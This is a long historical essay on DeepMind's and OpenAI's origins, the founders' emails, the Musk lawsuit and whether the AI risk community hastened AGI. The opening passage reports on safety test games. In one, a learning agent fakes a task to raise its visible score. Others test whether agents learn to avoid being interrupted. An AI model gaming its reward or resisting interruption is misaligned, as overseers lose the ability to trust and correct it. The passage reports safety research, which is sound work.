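In the first four games, the agent sees one score, and the researchers keep a hidden one that measures what they want. An agent that fakes the watering, for instance, gets a high visible score and a low hidden one. The researchers tested A2C and Rainbow, two of the best learning programs of the time, and neither solved the problems satisfactorily.

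Two of the games also show that solving one problem can make another worse. Q-learning is safely interruptible because it calculates the value of each move as if the agent will make the best possible move next, whatever really happens. For the same reason, it ignores the effect of the whisky. It values drinking as if the agent will collect the points and then walk straight to its goal, although most of the agent's moves will be random. Sarsa takes the random moves into account, which lowers the value it gives to drinking, but without modification it also learns to avoid interruptions.

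The games are far simpler than anything an AGI would face. Their designers knew in advance what could go wrong, and they could keep a hidden score only because they already knew the right answer. An agent that passed all eight tests might still fail in a way nobody had thought of.

### Legg's position in 2018

Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and worked on its safety team, remembers AGI safety as less central to the company than these papers might suggest. In *What just happened?* (2026), he writes that by the time he arrived, Hassabis had "almost all the executive power" and Legg "seemed to be somewhat sidelined".

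According to Ngo, Legg had recently founded two teams, one that worked on AGI safety and one that tried to build AGI. The second, called the AGI team, was secretive, and some of Ngo's friends at the company nicknamed it the "danger team". Both teams took AGI unusually seriously for DeepMind, and both had trouble recruiting. The safety team mostly hired people without a conventional machine learning background. The AGI team consisted mainly of engineers, because few research scientists wanted to concentrate on AGI.

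The AGI team trained programs to control characters in virtual worlds. For a time it was building a huge world called Gaia, in which the characters would hunt and eat one another. The team hoped they would become intelligent much as animals had. Ngo does not think anything came of it. The project resembles the artificial evolution that Legg had proposed in his thesis ten years earlier.

Ngo sees the two teams as an example of "self-sabotaging" safety work, since Legg was trying both to make AGI safe and to bring it about. Legg had earlier argued that safety research needs a concrete design to study, which gave him a reason to do both. But that argument justifies a team that builds AGI only if the team's work helps the safety researchers more than it shortens the time they have, and Ngo gives no sign that Gaia helped them.

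Ngo's account is one employee's memory after eight years, in an essay arguing that safety researchers helped to speed up AI. He did not see how much influence Legg had before 2018, and he hedges with "seemed" and "somewhat". Still, he is well placed to describe the safety team, and his account of its recruiting trouble fits the reluctance to discuss AGI that Legg himself described. That reluctance survived even at a company founded to build AGI, probably in part because DeepMind had grown by hiring academics who came to do good research and did not necessarily share the founders' goal.

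### How far DeepMind changed

The community most clearly influenced whom DeepMind hired and what they studied. By the end of 2017 the company employed people whose job was to prevent an AGI from doing harm, and it had published work with both an Oxford institute and a competitor. Few other companies had anything similar. Legg deserves more of the credit than Hassabis, because he had cared about the problem before they met and ran the work himself. Hassabis paid for the work and helped make the subject respectable.

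Safety work seems to have taken up only a small part of DeepMind's budget. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, published in 2017, has eight authors, and DeepMind spent £200 million on staff that year. The number of authors is only a rough guide to the size of the safety team.

There is also no known case before 2018 of DeepMind delaying or dropping a project because of the danger from AGI. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol fourteen months after the founders signed the open letter, but this broke no promise because the letter contained no request to slow down. Hassabis could also reasonably argue that a Go program threatens nobody and that the time for caution would come later, but this makes his caution hard to test. At Asilomar he proposed a long pause for verification, but there was no published rule for when it should begin.

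He has continued to warn about AI races. In February 2025 he told Axios (2025) that the more AI became a race, the harder it would be to keep it safe, and that rules would work only if most nations agreed to them. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), by June 2026 he was describing "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and worrying about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories, which include his own.

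## How fear of DeepMind led to OpenAI, 2014 to 2018

By the time of the Asilomar conference, Musk was supporting a rival laboratory, OpenAI. Altman, Musk and a group of researchers had announced it as a non-profit in December 2015. They agreed with Hassabis that AGI was possible and dangerous, but did not want Google and DeepMind to control it.

The founders' emails are the best evidence for this. In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, for turning what he called a charity into a business. The case made many emails public, and OpenAI published others in its defence. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, collects both sets. Each side had a reason to pick emails that helped its case, and some passages are missing. Still, the founders wrote the emails years before the lawsuit, when they had less reason to worry about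 how they would look in court.

The verdict is less useful as evidence, because no court has ruled on why the founders started OpenAI. On 18 May 2026, after a trial in Oakland, California, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had acted lawfully, and Musk said he would appeal. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reported that an antitrust question was still open.

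### "Someone other than Google"

Altman, who ran the start-up funder Y Combinator, wrote to Musk on 25 May 2015 that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would pay its staff like a start-up but hold the technology for the world through a non-profit. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation.

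Altman sent a fuller plan on 24 June. Seven to ten people would begin work on the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". When it was unclear how to use the technology for the good of the world, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who funded Open Philanthropy. Altman also proposed holding back a letter about regulation until the project was under way, and Musk replied, "Agree on all."

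Even if nobody can stop AI, a second laboratory can affect how soon it arrives and how much care the first one takes. Altman's argument leaves this out, and neither man raised it in the published emails.

The founders wanted to appear neutral in public. Brockman wrote on 22 November that he hoped to shift the conversation towards humanity winning "rather than any particular group or company". Musk, who was thinking about competitors, replied the same day that OpenAI should announce $1 billion in funding, because the planned $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever other donors did not. On 11 December, he told the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin by organizations you know well".

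Musk stated OpenAI's purpose most directly on 27 April 2016, in a reply for a New York Times columnist. He argued for spreading AI's power widely so that no single firm or individual could control it, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI."

### Musk's quarrel with Larry Page

At the trial, Musk traced OpenAI's founding to his argument with Page about whether machines might replace people. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist,'" he testified, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*. He said that when he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived.

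Musk and Page had been close. Musk often stayed at Page's house, and Page once said he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity, according to am730's *OpenAI訴訟案 馬斯克上庭作供 揭與Google創辦人反面過程*, a Hong Kong report on Musk's testimony.

Page's position sounds less strange if digital minds could have lives as valuable as human ones, because preferring people just for being human would then be a prejudice. A reader commenting on *OpenAI Email Archives* suspected that Page, if pressed, would have welcomed only machines that kept what people value about humanity. But in the open contest between minds that Page predicted, the machines best at competing would win, and they might not keep any of what people value.

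The dates do not fit Musk's explanation very well. The New York Times placed the quarrel at his birthday party in July 2015, but he had agreed to Altman's plan on 24 June, so a quarrel that late cannot have started the project. The biographer Walter Isaacson dated the argument to 2013, two years before OpenAI but close to Musk's attempt to buy DeepMind. Musk and Page may well have argued more than once, since Musk has described late-night talks about AI safety at Page's house and called the insult "the last straw". Most likely, Musk came to distrust Page over a long disagreement, and the quarrel at the party made him surer of a decision he had already made.

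Musk also testified that he came up with the idea for OpenAI and chose to make it a non-profit, according to Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2*. Altman makes both proposals in the published emails. Musk questioned the structure on 20 November 2015 and suggested an ordinary company with a non-profit beside it. He and Altman may have discussed these ideas earlier in person, but the documents do not support his claim that they were his alone.

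### The influence of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book on AI risk came out about ten months before Altman's first email. According to another comment on *OpenAI Email Archives*, Musk and Altman both read it and each met Bostrom at least once in 2015. Musk and Bostrom did speak in the same session in Puerto Rico that January. But neither Bostrom nor his book comes up in the published emails.

Musk's fear had already led him to invest in DeepMind and try to buy it before the book came out, so the book cannot have started it. It may have given him better arguments for what he already believed. The timing makes it more plausible that the book started Altman's fear, but timing alone is weak evidence.

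Bostrom's book may have persuaded Altman and Musk that superintelligence was dangerous, but they did not adopt his view of what would help. At Asilomar, Bostrom hoped the leading developer would be far enough ahead to slow down at the critical stage, whereas Altman and Musk set out to reduce DeepMind's lead.

### Why Hassabis frightened them

OpenAI's founders saw Hassabis's hope for a single AGI project as a plan for one man to rule everyone. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," Musk wrote on 22 February 2016. He thought it would be very bad if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, told Musk they also worried that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship".

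The emails contain little evidence that Hassabis wanted to be a dictator, and Musk's case against him was sometimes absurd. According to the *Book review* of Mallaby's biography, Musk called Hassabis an evil genius and cited his work on a computer game called *Evil Genius* as evidence. But the founders had reason to worry whatever Hassabis's character, because whoever ran the only AGI project would have enormous power, and nobody could be sure what Hassabis, his successor or Google would do with it.

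Hassabis and OpenAI's founders were both trying to prevent a disaster. Hassabis feared a race to build AI, so he wanted only one laboratory to work on it. This plan made more likely what OpenAI's founders feared, which was a single laboratory with no rival. They responded by starting a second laboratory, which made a race more likely.

The emails also strengthen Hassabis's complaint that Musk double-crossed him. When Musk heard DeepMind's plans at the safety board meeting in August 2015, he had already agreed to Altman's proposal for a rival. He therefore had a serious conflict of interest at the meeting, although DeepMind's plans did not give him the idea for a rival. The case against Hoffman is less clear, since the published emails do not show what he knew about OpenAI that summer. They also do not show whether either man used anything he had heard.

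### Competition for staff

OpenAI first competed with DeepMind over researchers. On the morning of OpenAI's launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day. He said DeepMind's people were cornering researchers at NIPS, the field's main conference. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised its founding researchers' salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked them to promise to ignore all counteroffers.

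DeepMind's offers may not have been so massive. The only one with a figure in the emails was $250,000 a year, to a researcher named John, probably OpenAI's co-founder John Schulman. Other companies paid or offered far more. Ian Goodfellow, whom OpenAI was trying to hire in February 2016, was earning $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year at Google. Facebook had verbally offered one of OpenAI's founders about $1.25 million a year. Several researchers were therefore willing to earn much less at OpenAI, which supports Altman's view that they cared about its mission.

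Sutskever, one of the two students Google had hired with Hinton, was the most important recruit. Musk testified that Page and Google's other founder, Sergey Brin, repeatedly tried to keep Sutskever, and that Page never spoke to Musk again after Sutskever left. The hire, rather than the earlier argument about speciesism, seems to have ended Page and Musk's friendship.

Musk's fear of DeepMind led him to push OpenAI to move faster and pay whatever it took. On 19 February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind's chance of "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years, and he asked for "a high sense of urgency". Sutskever, OpenAI's chief researcher, did not think AGI was close. He replied that nobody could build AI yet because the key ideas were missing.

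### Whether sharing AI would make it safer

In March 2016, in draft answers for Wired magazine, Brockman explained why a second laboratory, OpenAI, would make the world safer. If many AI agents had about the same abilities, he wrote, they could keep any one bad actor in check. OpenAI would therefore give away its research in the short term, though it might hold back something dangerous later.

On 2 January 2016, a correspondent whose name is missing from the published copy warned Musk that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger, and pointed him to a post on the blog Slate Star Codex. Sutskever summarized the post's argument for his colleagues. If AI one day improves very suddenly, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then sharing the research with everyone would let an unscrupulous person with enough computers build the unsafe one first. The balance Brockman hoped for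 would never form, because the first AI to improve suddenly would leave the others behind.

Sutskever agreed and answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that "open" meant that everyone should share the benefits, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment in the meantime. Musk agreed, replying "Yup."

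This answer deals with the danger of publishing a blueprint, but it weakens the original case for OpenAI. If OpenAI kept its most advanced work secret, outsiders could no longer use that work to keep anyone in check. They would have to trust OpenAI, much as DeepMind had asked them to trust its secret board.

### The struggle for money and control in 2017

In 2017 the founders realised that a small non-profit could not keep up. Sutskever explained on 12 June that a large computer cluster had previously let a laboratory run many experiments at once but could not speed up a single large one. A university with fewer machines could still compete, because each of its experiments was as big as Google's. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of chips in one experiment, so a laboratory now needed 10 to 100 times as many machines to stay competitive.

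OpenAI had 600 graphics processors, the chips that researchers use to train neural networks, and Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000. On 12 July he asked for 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million, plus $5–6 million a year to run. He thought AGI would eventually take less than $10 billion in hardware. He wanted OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", which went well beyond keeping other developers in check.

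Donations fell far short of the billion dollars that Musk had wanted to announce. OpenAI (2024) wrote that the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others. By these figures, it had received roughly an eighth of the billion. DeepMind spent more on staff in 2017 alone than the non-profit received in donations.

Musk and the other founders agreed that summer to create a company that could take investors' money, but not on who would control it. In a December post, OpenAI (2024) showed that Musk had registered a company for this purpose on 15 September 2017. He wanted to own more than half the shares and be chief executive.

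Musk said his control would be temporary. On 13 September he proposed to appoint four directors, with three seats for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. He expected the board to grow to about 16, when his four seats would be a quarter of the votes. But he also proposed that all but one of the existing directors would have to approve each new member. With seven directors, any two could block an addition, so Musk's four appointees could have kept their majority for as long as he liked.

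Sutskever and Brockman objected a week later. They wrote that Musk said he did not want to control the final AGI but had shown them that "absolute control is extremely important to you". They said OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to give Musk the power they feared Hassabis would have. Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes this as the power struggle that led to Altman becoming chief executive.

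A donor named Holden was unhappy about the plan to seek profits and suggested he might give more if OpenAI stayed a non-profit, according to a summary sent to Musk on 22 September. The donor was almost certainly Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, which made its $30 million grant to OpenAI that year. Karnofsky later joined OpenAI's board. So people in the risk community were helping to fund DeepMind's new rival, despite their reservations about investors.

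### Musk's warning and the turn to investors

On 31 January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, a founding OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, sent Musk a count of the papers submitted to a leading AI conference. Google had 83, while the top universities had 20 to 30 each. Within an hour, Musk told OpenAI's leaders that they were on "a path of certain failure relative to Google".

The count was weak evidence, and Brockman replied that OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers. Later that day, Karpathy made a better argument, based on money. He estimated that DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting computing power, and noted that Google could easily afford it. If OpenAI could not compete but kept publishing, it might help Google "for free". Karpathy suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla and using Tesla's revenue to pay for AI. Musk called this "exactly right".

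OpenAI's leaders refused, and Musk left the board in February. On 26 December 2018, he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%", unless it changed dramatically and raised billions of dollars a year. He was right about the cost but underestimated OpenAI's ability to raise the money. By the time of the trial, investors valued the company at $852 billion.

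For a while, Altman considered selling a new digital currency, but OpenAI's safety staff had concerns and he dropped the idea. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit would own anything above that. Hoffman was one of the two lead investors, and Altman was already discussing a multi-billion-dollar investment. Microsoft invested that year, although the founders had wanted to keep AGI out of another large company's hands.

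They also tried to limit the race. The draft charter that Altman sent Musk on 2 April 2018 committed OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first, typically when it had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This is a more concrete promise than most companies have made. But OpenAI would decide which projects qualified, and its leaders had privately feared that the head of the leading project could become a dictator.

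### Fear, distrust and ambition

The founders often mixed up the danger of an unsafe AGI, which would do something its owner did not want, with the danger of one person controlling an AGI. An AGI that did exactly what its owner wanted could be just as bad for everyone else. Solving the first problem would make the second worse, because a dictator could then rely on the AGI.

OpenAI's founders did fear unsafe AI. In November 2015 Altman planned to require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. In January 2018 Brockman wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." But this fear does not explain why they needed another laboratory, since they could have paid for safety research, as Musk did through the Future of Life Institute, or pressed harder for regulation.

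Distrust of Google's control explains the decision much better. It accounts for Altman's first email, the non-profit structure and the promise to share the benefits. Sutskever and Brockman showed a similar distrust of control by someone on their own side when they refused Musk's terms, at the risk of losing their largest donor.

Ambition is clearest in Musk. He had tried to buy DeepMind, and Mallaby thinks he was still so bitter about losing it that he wanted nobody to build AI if he could not. He then sought control of OpenAI, and in 2023 he started xAI, another AI company. The trial judge called it "ironic" that he was creating a company in the same field despite the risks he described. One LessWrong commenter argued that Musk would have found some reason to build AGI himself even if Page had been careful. His conduct from 2014 to 2023 fits that view, but he would have acted in much the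 same way if he sincerely trusted only himself.

Altman is harder to judge. He supported keeping the non-profit in 2017 and said in 2022 that he had never held shares in OpenAI. But Sutskever and Brockman did not understand why he so wanted to be chief executive, and asked him in an email whether AGI was truly his "primary motivation". They had also acted partly out of self-interest, admitting in the same email that the prospect of money had kept them from raising the question of control sooner.

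### Anthropic

OpenAI's own staff later made a similar argument against it. In 2021, seven former leaders of the company formed Anthropic (WSOC-TV, *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*). They, too, were worried about safety at a leading laboratory and responded by starting another. Musk said in July 2026 that they had lost trust in Altman (The News International, *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI*, 2026). Musk was hostile to Altman, but distrust of a laboratory's leader had also been one of his own reasons for backing OpenAI.

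According to the *Book review*, OpenAI hurried out ChatGPT in 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product. In the same 2026 interview, Musk acknowledged that his attempt to balance Google's power had sped up the race.

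## The argument over whether early support for DeepMind brought AGI closer

Before Musk helped build what he feared, critics say, the early AI risk community had done the same by supporting DeepMind. They argue that the community gave the founders ideas, access to Thiel and most of their first money, and that without this help DeepMind would have started later or not at all.

### The case against the community

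Altman made the best-known statement of this view in 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had probably contributed more than anyone to the race for AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI and had helped DeepMind get money when the subject was "extremely outside the Overton window", or too strange for most people to discuss seriously. He added that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. The philosopher Émile Torres, who quoted the remark in the Salon article *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), thought Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky for complaining about the race.

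Altman can speak reliably about his own interest in AGI, but he had no part in founding DeepMind, so he was probably repeating what others had told him about its funding. He also had a reason to spread the blame, since Yudkowsky was already well known for warning that the kind of machine Altman's company wanted to build could kill everyone.

Torres agreed with him about the facts but drew a harsher conclusion. They wrote in Salon that without the Singularity Summit, DeepMind might never have got started, or at least not when it did. They also pointed to SL4, an email list that Yudkowsky started in 2001. Its advertised subjects included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", and Legg posted to it. Hagey, Altman's biographer, went further in a 2025 article whose title traced the whole AI revolution to Thiel's relationship with Yudkowsky.

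The small size of the early investments does not settle the argument. In 2010 hardly any investors would consider AGI, and Mallaby thinks Hassabis had no other plan if Thiel refused. Founders Fund paid for most of the early research, which led to the Atari program that caught Larry Page's attention. Google then spent far more on DeepMind than any start-up could have afforded, and its control of the company alarmed the founders of OpenAI. If DeepMind could not have started without the early AI risk community, that community shares responsibility for what followed.

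The argument that early support for DeepMind brought AGI closer fails if much the same thing would have happened without that support. The founders might have found another investor, or other laboratories might have done the same work at about the same time.

### Where the founders got the idea

The claim about ideas is the easiest to check. By his own account, Legg already had the goal of AGI when Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 and SL4 a year later. He wrote in December 2009 that he had expected AGI in about 2025 since 1999. Hassabis told an interviewer in 2010 that in 2005, a year before the institute's first Summit, he had chosen neuroscience as a route to AGI.

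The community may still have helped DeepMind's founders persist. Legg worked in a field where people rolled their eyes at AGI, and on SL4 and LessWrong he could discuss it with people who took it seriously, which can keep someone working on an unpopular idea. This is a much smaller contribution than Altman claimed, though, and his phrase about getting "many of us" interested is probably truer of OpenAI's founders than of DeepMind's.

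### Who else might have paid

Suppose Thiel had turned the founders down or never met them. The other investors in the first round put in about £300,000 between them. If they had still invested, this would have paid a few researchers for a year or two.

Hassabis and Legg could also have stayed in academic research and tried again later. Raising money would soon have become easier. At the end of 2012 Google agreed to pay $44 million for Hinton and his two students, and DeepMind's largest round came in 2013, after Thiel had lost interest. The 2013 investors were backing a company that had already done two years of research, and they might not have backed a plan alone. But anyone pitching that plan in 2013 could have pointed to the price of Hinton's team. A refusal in 2010 would therefore probably have delayed DeepMind by two or three years at most, unless the founders had given up.

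Other AGI companies also found investors. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, a 2023 podcast interview, Tallinn recalled investing in Vicarious, an American AGI start-up, at around the same time as DeepMind, and in a few other AGI groups. But Tallinn belonged to the early AI risk community, so his investments don't show that AGI companies could have raised money outside it.

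Thiel might have backed DeepMind even if the Singularity Institute had never existed. Nosek seems to have argued for the investment on ordinary venture capital grounds. Hassabis was prepared to spend a year getting a few minutes with Thiel, so he would probably have found another way to reach him. But nobody can know how Thiel would have responded to a stranger's plan for AGI if he had not already spent more than four years around people who took the idea seriously.

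### What Yudkowsky and Tallinn have said

Yudkowsky's view of his own part is hard to establish. Members of the community say he has admitted that he mainly succeeded in interesting people in AI and helping bring DeepMind and OpenAI into existence, and so made matters much worse by his own standards. One person who tried to recall his words instead remembered him saying that everyone had been getting along until Musk ruined it, which is a complaint about OpenAI rather than regret about DeepMind.

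The second version fits better with what Yudkowsky seems to have thought of DeepMind. According to another member of the community, he long believed it would be good for DeepMind to develop AGI without competitors. Yudkowsky has also written that Hassabis understood the problem better than many people, though the two did not quite agree. If that was his view, he had little reason to regret helping DeepMind until it had serious rivals.

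Tallinn has said much more, and his tone has changed. In 2018 he thought the work on AI risk had gone very well since he joined it, except that nobody knew how much time was left. In April 2023 he said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* that "Plan A failed". He had put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups in the hope of steering AI towards safety, but Anthropic and other laboratories he had funded would not sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause, although people in the industry were worried in private.

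His regret was about influence, because he had bought a voice inside the companies and they had not acted as he hoped. He has defended himself on the question of whether his money sped them up. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he had always been torn between wanting a say in AI companies and not wanting to speed them up, so he bought stakes just large enough to be heard. In 2024 he told Manifold, a podcast by the physicist Steve Hsu, that he also wanted to "displace investors that do not care".

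That defence depends on Tallinn displacing other investors. If a company can raise all the money it wants without him, his investment doesn't speed it up and takes the place of one from someone less worried, but if it can't, his investment helps it go faster. The defence works for DeepMind's second round, where his fund supplied only an estimated 4 per cent of the money. It doesn't work for Founders Fund in the first round, because the fund put in most of the money when few others were interested.

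A small stake gives an investor little influence. In April 2026, again on Manifold, Tallinn said he did not think he could make any of the companies do something it did not want to do. He also said that individual investors in Anthropic had less say as the board grew. Displacing a careless investor might therefore make little difference to how a company behaved, and that investor could put the same money into a competitor.

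In the same interview, Tallinn said Hassabis had hoped to build a comfortable lead over everyone else, then stop and use that lead to make AGI safe. This helps explain the early support. To someone who believed in the plan, a faster DeepMind was safer because its lead would be longer. Tallinn said the plan stopped working once OpenAI existed, followed by Anthropic and xAI. People and ideas moved between the companies, which kept them close together, so a company that slowed down would only drop out of the race. Any speed the early supporters had added remained, but it no longer gave DeepMind a lead to use for safety.

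He now doubts that anyone working on AI risk can be sure of doing good. "Sign uncertainties are everywhere," he told Manifold, meaning that people can be more confident that their work will have an effect than that the effect will be positive. His example was technical safety research, some of which has helped developers make AI more capable.

Others in the community are less troubled. They had expected AGI to come from a financial firm or from a technology company with no interest in the danger, and they think it much better that DeepMind and OpenAI took the lead. This defence is reasonable if AGI was going to arrive at about the same time anyway. If early support brought it much closer, they would also have to show that the added caution outweighed the lost time.

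### AI research without DeepMind

Neither DeepMind nor its supporters contributed to the result that set off the boom in AI. Hinton had spent decades researching neural networks (Fortune, 2023). In 2012 he and two of his students at the University of Toronto entered a contest to label photographs. Their network had learned from 1.2 million labelled pictures, using two graphics processors made for video games. It was allowed five guesses for each new picture, and all five were wrong about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the next best entry.

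DeepMind learned more from Toronto than the other way around. Its Atari program used the same general type of network as Toronto's, and the Atari paper's lead author had been Hinton's doctoral student.

Large companies were also entering the field without any push from DeepMind. Google started Google Brain, a neural network group, in 2011. A year later Baidu bid millions for Hinton's team. In 2017 eight researchers, none of them from DeepMind, published the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT and nearly every other large language model. Most worked at Google, and the group was trying to improve machine translation.

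The companies wanted better products, not AGI, so the critics could be partly right. A laboratory that openly aimed at general intelligence could attract researchers and money that a translation project could not. But the transformer shows that a company can make great progress towards AGI while working on something much narrower. Such progress would have continued even if DeepMind had never opened.

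### What DeepMind added to the pace

DeepMind's first famous result was a program that learned to play Atari games, which it announced in December 2013 and described more fully in 2015. The program received only the screen's pixels and the score. A neural network estimated how many points each possible move would eventually earn, and Q-learning corrected the estimates as the program played. The program stored its past experiences and learned from random samples of them, which the researchers compared to how the brain replays memories, a subject close to Hassabis's work. The same program, with the same settings, learned 49 games, and on more than half of them it scored at least three-quarters as well as a professional games tester.

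Earlier game-playing programs had mostly relied on rules or features that people had designed for one game. The Atari program used a single method to learn many games from raw images, which was close to what Legg had said in 2011 would be a sign that AGI was approaching. But it did not carry over what it learned from one game to another, so it met only half of his test.

AlphaGo combined neural networks with search. One network learned to suggest promising moves from millions of positions in human games, then improved by playing against itself. A second network estimated who was winning. The program used both to decide which possible continuations to examine. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil, and the following March it beat Lee Sedol. Many experts had thought such a win was about ten years away.

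Other researchers were working on the same idea. In November 2015, Facebook published a Go program that combined a neural network with search and played like a strong amateur. Without DeepMind, another group would probably have built a program that beat the best human players a few years later. Facebook's program is one of the few direct clues to how far ahead DeepMind was, though a lead at Go was not necessarily a lead towards AGI.

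A later version, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi without any human games to copy. Tallinn brought it up on Manifold years later, in 2024, when developers of language models were worried about running out of human writing. The result had become relevant to AGI because AlphaZero had produced all its own training data by playing, and perhaps developers of language models could also turn computing power into data.

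The attention that AlphaGo drew probably mattered more than its methods. DeepMind estimated that over 200 million people watched the match against Lee. The win over Fan was announced on 27 January 2016, and Musk sent his anxious emails about DeepMind to OpenAI's leaders within the next four weeks. He had feared DeepMind since before AlphaGo, but the timing suggests that the result made his fear worse. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion, Ke Jie, and two months later China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. A national plan takes longer than two months to prepare, so the match can at most have added to existing interest.

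DeepMind has continued to put pressure on its rivals. According to Axios, Mallaby was surprised by how effectively Google and Hassabis had responded to OpenAI with Gemini, their family of AI models, which put OpenAI into a "code red" to keep up. Much of the strength behind this response came from Google, DeepMind's parent company. The Next Web reported that Hassabis expected in 2024 that Google would spend more than $100 billion on AI over time. Google would have had most of that money without DeepMind, but it might not have been as determined to spend it on AGI.

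DeepMind may also have contributed less to progress towards AGI than its fame suggests. When introducing Hassabis, the host of a World Economic Forum discussion named AlphaGo and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as the breakthroughs. Neither was a direct step towards ChatGPT. DeepMind also employed hundreds of talented researchers who would otherwise have worked elsewhere. If some of them would have worked on language models, DeepMind's long focus on games may have slowed the development of those models.

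### A rough estimate

A simple calculation puts the parts of the argument together:

months by which AGI came closer = p × d × s

- **p** is the chance that, without the community, nobody would have funded DeepMind when Thiel did.
- **d** is the number of months by which DeepMind would then have been delayed.
- **s** is the share of that delay that would have carried over to AGI.

Suppose there was a 60 per cent chance that the founders would have missed Thiel's money without the community, and a 50 per cent chance that nobody else would have replaced the money. Then p is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. If DeepMind would then have started 12 months later, and half of that delay would have carried over to AGI, the community brought AGI closer by an expected 0.3 × 12 × 0.5, or 1.8 months.

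This is an average of two cases. On these numbers, there is a 70 per cent chance that the early support made no difference, and a 30 per cent chance that it brought AGI six months closer.

The inputs are only illustrations, so it helps to see what happens when each one changes while the other two stay the same:

| Input | Value in the example | Values someone could defend | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
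| Chance that nobody else would have paid | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.6 to 4.2 months |
| Delay to DeepMind | 12 months | 3 to 36 months | 0.45 to 5.4 months |
| Share of the delay that carries over to AGI | 0.5 | 0.02 to 1 | 2 days to 3.6 months |

Because the inputs multiply, doubling any of them doubles the answer. The share is therefore the most important input, because people know least about it. Its highest value is 50 times its lowest, compared with 12 times for the delay and 7 times for the chance of funding. The estimate of how much closer the community brought AGI ranges from about four hours, with all three inputs at their lowest values, to about 25 months, with all three at their highest.

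DeepMind's funding history helps estimate the first two inputs. Mallaby's remark that there was no plan B suggests a fairly high chance that nobody else would have funded DeepMind, and the rush of money after 2012 makes a delay of much more than two years unlikely.

The share of a delay at DeepMind that would have carried over to AGI depends on what would have happened if DeepMind had started later. If the growth of computing power sets the pace of AI, the share is very low, because a laboratory that starts late has faster machines and can catch up. It is also low if other researchers were about to make the same discoveries. It is high if Google would have moved much more slowly without DeepMind to buy, and OpenAI without DeepMind to fear. It could even be negative, meaning that a later start would have brought AGI sooner, if DeepMind kept good researchers away from language models.

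A chance of 0.4, a delay of 24 months and a share of 0.1 seem more plausible than the values in the example, and multiplying them gives 0.96 months. The share is little more than a guess. It is low because much of the route to today's systems ran through Toronto, Google Brain and OpenAI. Someone who believes that OpenAI would not have existed without DeepMind would need a much higher share. A share of 1 gives nearly ten months.

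## The argument over whether warnings about AI started the race

In 2011 Legg worried that secret panic about AGI among companies or governments might lead to an arms race. Critics of the early AI risk community now say its own warnings led to one. The community told able and wealthy people that AGI was possible, enormously powerful and dangerous, and some of them decided they had better build it themselves.

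This charge is broader than the one about DeepMind's funding. It could be true even if DeepMind would easily have found another investor, because the warnings also reached the people who started OpenAI and Anthropic.

Hassabis himself gave one of the most consequential warnings. On a visit to SpaceX, he told Musk that he was working on the most important project in the world, superintelligence. Musk replied that this was one reason to settle Mars, where people could take refuge if AI turned on them. Hassabis said that AI would follow them there. Ben Hoffman, a writer close to the risk community, quoted a magazine profile's account of the exchange in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017). According to Hoffman, arguments by people such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom had already worried Musk, but Musk had hoped that Mars would be far enough away.

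### The first objections to OpenAI

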